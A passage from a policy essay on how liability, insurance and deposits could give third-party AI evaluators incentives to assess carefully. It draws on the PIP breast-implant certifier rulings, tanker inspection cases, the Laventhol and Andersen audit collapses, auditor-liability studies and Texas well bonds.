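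The Cour de cassation rejected both the Aix and Paris start dates for TÜV Rheinland's liability. The Aix court had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have caught it. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but therefore sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. Its *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), issued the same day, rejected the Paris date as too late, because the missing purchases were visible before 2006. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings, both from 2024, that a certifier can be liable in the PIP cases.

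Individual awards have been modest. Thirteen women won an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). A later ruling gave 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs a little over €10 million in total, Implant Register reports, which is about the same per person. The Toulon court did not set the first final awards until January 2026, when it gave 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the news agency EFE. Their lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years.

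If all 20,000 women in the large Toulon case received €16,555 each, the total would be about €331 million. TÜV Rheinland could probably survive that, since it had an operating profit of €242 million in 2025 on revenue of almost €3 billion (TÜV Rheinland, 2026). METR's $17 million from the Audacious Project would cover only about a twentieth of that total.

The case also shows the risk of an insurance policy that applies an excess to each claim. One missed mismatch produced thousands of small claims. If a certifier's policy had an excess of €100,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing on a claim for €16,555, and the certifier would owe the whole €331 million itself. Evaluators' policies should therefore treat all claims from one mistake as a single claim, with one excess. The limit would then also apply only once, so it has to be large enough to cover all the claimants together.

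TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary did much of the auditing at PIP as a subcontractor, and the Cour de cassation held it liable along with the certifier. For AI, requiring financial backing from subcontractors too is a better model than requiring it only from the firm that signs the report.

Limits on insurance can fail too. Builders stopped work on a Lyon hospital in 2002 because of serious structural faults. According to Lyon Capitale's *Construction chaotique de l'hôpital Mermoz*, an appeal court later confirmed that the building inspector shared responsibility with the builder, the architect and others. The damages run to tens of millions of euros. The inspector's insurer must cover its customer without limit because it couldn't prove that the contract included the excess and cap it relied on. This helped the victims, but an insurer that expects such rulings will charge more or refuse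 to insure inspectors.

### Ship inspectors after two oil spills

Classification societies are private organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Shipowners choose and pay the societies. Many governments also delegate legally required safety inspections to them, much as the FRONTIER Act would delegate AI assessments to IVOs.

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. RINA, an Italian classification society, had renewed the ship's certificate weeks before, despite signs of corrosion. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others of causing pollution. They fined RINA €375,000, and the defendants also faced about €200 million in damages. RINA claimed immunity because it had acted for Malta, where the ship was registered. France's highest court rejected this defence in 2012, partly because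 RINA had taken part in the trial. Total paid most of the damages, which fits the earlier point that victims usually pursue the richest defendant.

Spain had less success after the *Prestige* sank off its coast in 2002. It sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the tanker, for about $1 billion in New York. A federal appeals court ruled against Spain in 2012 because it hadn't shown that the bureau was reckless. The judges didn't decide whether a reckless classification society would be liable to a foreign coastal state.

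The EU used a narrower rule for inspectors who work on a government's behalf. Directive 2009/15/EC applies when a court makes a member state compensate victims of a shipping accident and the inspector was at fault. The state can then recover money from the inspector, under these terms:

| Inspector's fault | Kind of harm | Lowest cap that a state may set |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful act or gross negligence | Injury, death or property damage | No cap; the inspector pays for the harm it caused |
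| Ordinary negligence or recklessness | Injury or death | €4 million |
| Ordinary negligence or recklessness | Property damage | €2 million |

Suppose an inspector's ordinary carelessness leads to €10 million of property damage, and a court orders the state to pay. If the state has set the lowest cap allowed, it recovers €2 million from the inspector and taxpayers bear the other €8 million. If the inspector was grossly negligent, the state recovers the full €10 million. The minimum caps are small compared with the cost of a large spill, and lower than the €5 million and €2.5 million in the 2001 version of the rule. They also don't help victims directly, because they only affect how much the state recovers from its inspector.

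Even so, the structure would suit AI better than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, which would protect even a reckless IVO. A small cap keeps ordinary mistakes insurable, and removing it for gross negligence means that a firm can't skip an inspection and rely on the cap to limit what it owes. But lawyers will fight over whether a mistake was grossly negligent, because so much money depends on it. The scheme also depends on inspectors being able to pay when the cap is removed, which the directive's amounts don't guarantee.

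### Two audit firms that collapsed

Laventhol & Horwath was the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in November 1990. It faced more than 100 lawsuits, many over audits of companies that had failed. Because the firm was a general partnership, its partners were personally liable for claims it couldn't pay. Present and former partners eventually agreed to pay about $48 million to settle with creditors.

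Claims were probably the main cause of Laventhol's collapse, but the firm had also borrowed heavily to expand, and the property and hotel businesses that provided much of its work were in trouble. Partners had good reason to leave before the next large judgment, and when they left, the firm lost the income that might have paid it.

Arthur Andersen was far larger, with about 85,000 staff worldwide and more than $9 billion in revenue in 2001. It had already paid large settlements, including $110 million over its audits of the appliance maker Sunbeam, without any threat to its survival. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the public learned that Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June.

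Clients had begun leaving Andersen before the charge, and they left much faster after it. A convicted firm couldn't audit public companies, so Andersen agreed to stop that work by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. Claims over Enron might eventually have ruined Andersen, but the prosecution and the loss of clients ruined it sooner.

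Andersen's collapse also hurt the people with claims against it. In early 2002, while it still had a business to save, it reportedly offered Enron's investors and creditors around $750 million. Investors later got roughly $100 million from the American firm and its international arm. An AI evaluator could collapse even faster, since its main assets are its staff and its access to a few developers. A deposit held by a third party would still be there to pay claims after the evaluator's income had stopped.

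Andersen's failure left four large international audit firms instead of five. When prosecutors investigated KPMG over tax shelters in 2005, they let it avoid trial by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. That was probably sensible, but it suggests that the threat of closing a firm becomes less credible as its competitors disappear. A government with three IVOs would also struggle to make that threat credible.

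### Do auditors work better when they have more to lose?

British audit partners traditionally risked their personal savings if a claim exceeded their firm's assets and insurance. The law began to let audit firms become limited companies around 1990, and from 2001 they could become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners who weren't involved in the faulty work. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) studies British firms that made the change and finds no evidence that audit quality fell afterward. A fall would be expected if personal exposure had kept partners careful.

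This null result is useful but has limits. Firms chose when to switch, and those with more to fear from lawsuits were more likely to switch, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their audits. A firm's own assets, insurance and reputation were still at risk after it switched. Researchers also have to infer audit quality from clients' accounts and auditors' opinions, so they could miss a small decline.

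Contrary evidence comes from the United States, where Congress passed a law in 1995 that made it harder for investors to sue over misleading accounts and often limited an auditor's share of the damages. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied financially troubled companies that went bankrupt before and after the change. After the law passed, auditors were less likely to have warned that these companies might not survive. This is consistent with lower liability making auditors less cautious, but other changes in the 1990s may also explain it, since many auditors were setting up limited liability partnerships at the time.

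Audit firms in China could organise as partnerships, whose partners risked their own wealth, or as limited companies, which by law needed as little as 300,000 yuan of capital (about $44,000 at 2010 exchange rates). Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) compared the two kinds of firm's opinions on listed companies and found that partnerships were more likely to give qualified opinions, which state a reservation about the accounts. But cautious auditors might prefer to form partnerships, so the comparison can't show whether the partners' greater financial risk caused the difference.

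The government then pushed large audit firms to convert from limited companies into special general partnerships, in which a grossly negligent partner has unlimited liability while the other partners' losses stay limited. He, Pan and Tian (2017) compared audits before and after the conversions, which began in 2010, and found that auditors became more likely to qualify their opinions.

This is better evidence because the firms didn't freely choose to convert. But China was also encouraging its audit firms to merge and grow, which could have changed their behaviour too. A rise in the number of qualified opinions also doesn't necessarily mean that opinions became more accurate. An auditor that fears a lawsuit might qualify its opinion on accounts that are sound, and an AI evaluator might fail a safe model for the same reason.

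The British and Chinese results may be compatible. A British partnership that gave up unlimited liability still had a business and an insurance policy to protect, while a Chinese limited company with $44,000 of capital had very little. Increasing the amount a firm can lose probably matters most when the firm starts with almost nothing at risk. This supports requiring a modest deposit from AI evaluators, but it gives no reason to expect that raising a $12 million deposit to $100 million would make their work much better.

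### Who leaves when the requirement rises

Texas provides the best evidence on bonding. An oil or gas producer has to plug its wells when it stops using them, but a small company could go bankrupt first and leave the state to pay. Many producers could avoid posting a bond until the state changed its law in 2001. Each producer then had to comply when it renewed its annual registration, so similar companies came under the rule at different times of the year. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used those differences in timing to measure the rule's effects.

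About one in 20 producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small and had worse environmental records than those that stayed, and larger companies took over many of their wells. The number of wells that small producers abandoned fell by more than half, and they broke fewer water-protection rules. Small producers also pumped less oil, but the state's total output barely changed because large companies produced most of it.

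The bonds that achieved this were small. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond. For a producer with ten wells, that came to $2,500 a well, which was probably less than it cost to plug most of them. This supports the theory that a stake can work without covering the full harm. It also helped that the surety companies that sold the bonds had a reason to turn away producers they didn't trust or charge them more.

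AI evaluators differ from the Texas well operators in two ways. An abandoned well is easy to find, so the state could tell who had failed to plug one, but a careless verdict on an AI system may stay hidden for years. Operators with little money also tended to do careless work, whereas some of the most respected AI evaluators are non-profits with few assets. A bond that excludes evaluators with little money would therefore remove some of the best ones while admitting a wealthy consulting firm with little experience.

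#### Fewer certifiers for medical devices

The PIP scandal led the EU to tighten its rules for the notified bodies that certify medical devices. Reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* strengthened the case for tighter rules in 2012, when they posed as the makers of a fake hip implant with known design flaws and found a certifier ready to approve it. The new law, which applied fully from May 2021, requires surprise audits at least once every five years. Certifiers must show that they are financially viable, and their insurance must match the risk of the devices they certify.

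Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the scandal. Only about 20 had approval under the new law when it took full effect. Manufacturers warned of long queues and said they would withdraw products, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50.

Money was probably not the main reason for the fall. The new law also demanded more qualified staff and more clinical evidence, and authorities were slow to approve applicants. Some of the certifiers that left may have been the lax ones the law was meant to remove. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effects of raising several requirements at once than about the effects of insurance or capital requirements.

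AI evaluation would have little spare capacity if evaluators left the market. If five IVOs did ten assessments a year each and two left, the other three would have to take on almost seven more each. Either they would have to grow very quickly, which is how Marcum got into trouble, or the government would have to let developers release models without an assessment. Europe could postpone its deadlines because older devices were already in use and most had a safety record, which a new AI model lacks.

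### Making room for small and non-profit evaluators

Tiered bond amounts would help if the tiers are based on the right measure. Texas based them on the number of wells, requiring $25,000 for up to ten, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. A producer with ten wells put up $2,500 per well, while one with 1,000 wells put up only $250 per well. This favours large firms, though most producers could afford the smallest tier.

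A deposit based on an evaluator's revenue or assets could be too small to deter skimping, because a small evaluator that can save $1 million by skimping on an assessment has as much reason to do so as a large one. If one assessment in five is checked, skimping raises the evaluator's chance of losing its deposit by about 21 percentage points. With a $1 million deposit, skimping would therefore cost it only about $208,000 on average, much less than the $1 million it would save.

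It would be better to set the deposit by how much the evaluator could save by cutting corners. If a narrow biosecurity test costs $200,000 more to do properly, and the supervisor checks one test in five, a deposit of about $1 million is enough. A specialist like SecureBio could then hold a fifth as much as an IVO whose full assessment costs $1 million more to do properly, and still have as much reason to be careful.

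The supervisor could also let small evaluators post a smaller deposit if they accepted more frequent checks. The extra checks would usually cost more than they saved, but they could be worthwhile if they kept a good evaluator in a market with only four others.

Evaluators could also share insurance. Suppose ten evaluators each need $50 million of cover but buy $100 million together. That would pay two full claims in a year, and each evaluator's premium should be much lower than for its own policy. But if all ten missed the same flaw, each would have only $10 million. Each evaluator would also still need its own deposit, used before the shared policy pays, to give it a reason to be careful.

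A donor could supply that deposit for a non-profit evaluator. A foundation that funds the evaluator's salaries might place $5 million of government bonds with the regulator, keep the interest, and lose the bonds if the evaluator skipped required work. The evaluator would then have to explain the loss to the foundation. That may be almost as strong an incentive as losing its own money, since a non-profit's money comes from donors. The foundation would also have a reason to ask how the evaluator does its work, though an evaluator with a single large donor might become too dependent on it.

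Some evaluators shouldn't need backing. If METR publishes an opinion that has no legal effect, a deposit rule would mainly discourage it from publishing. The government could require backing only for verdicts that the law relies on, such as an IVO's report under the FRONTIER Act. METR would then have to raise a deposit only if it wanted a licence.
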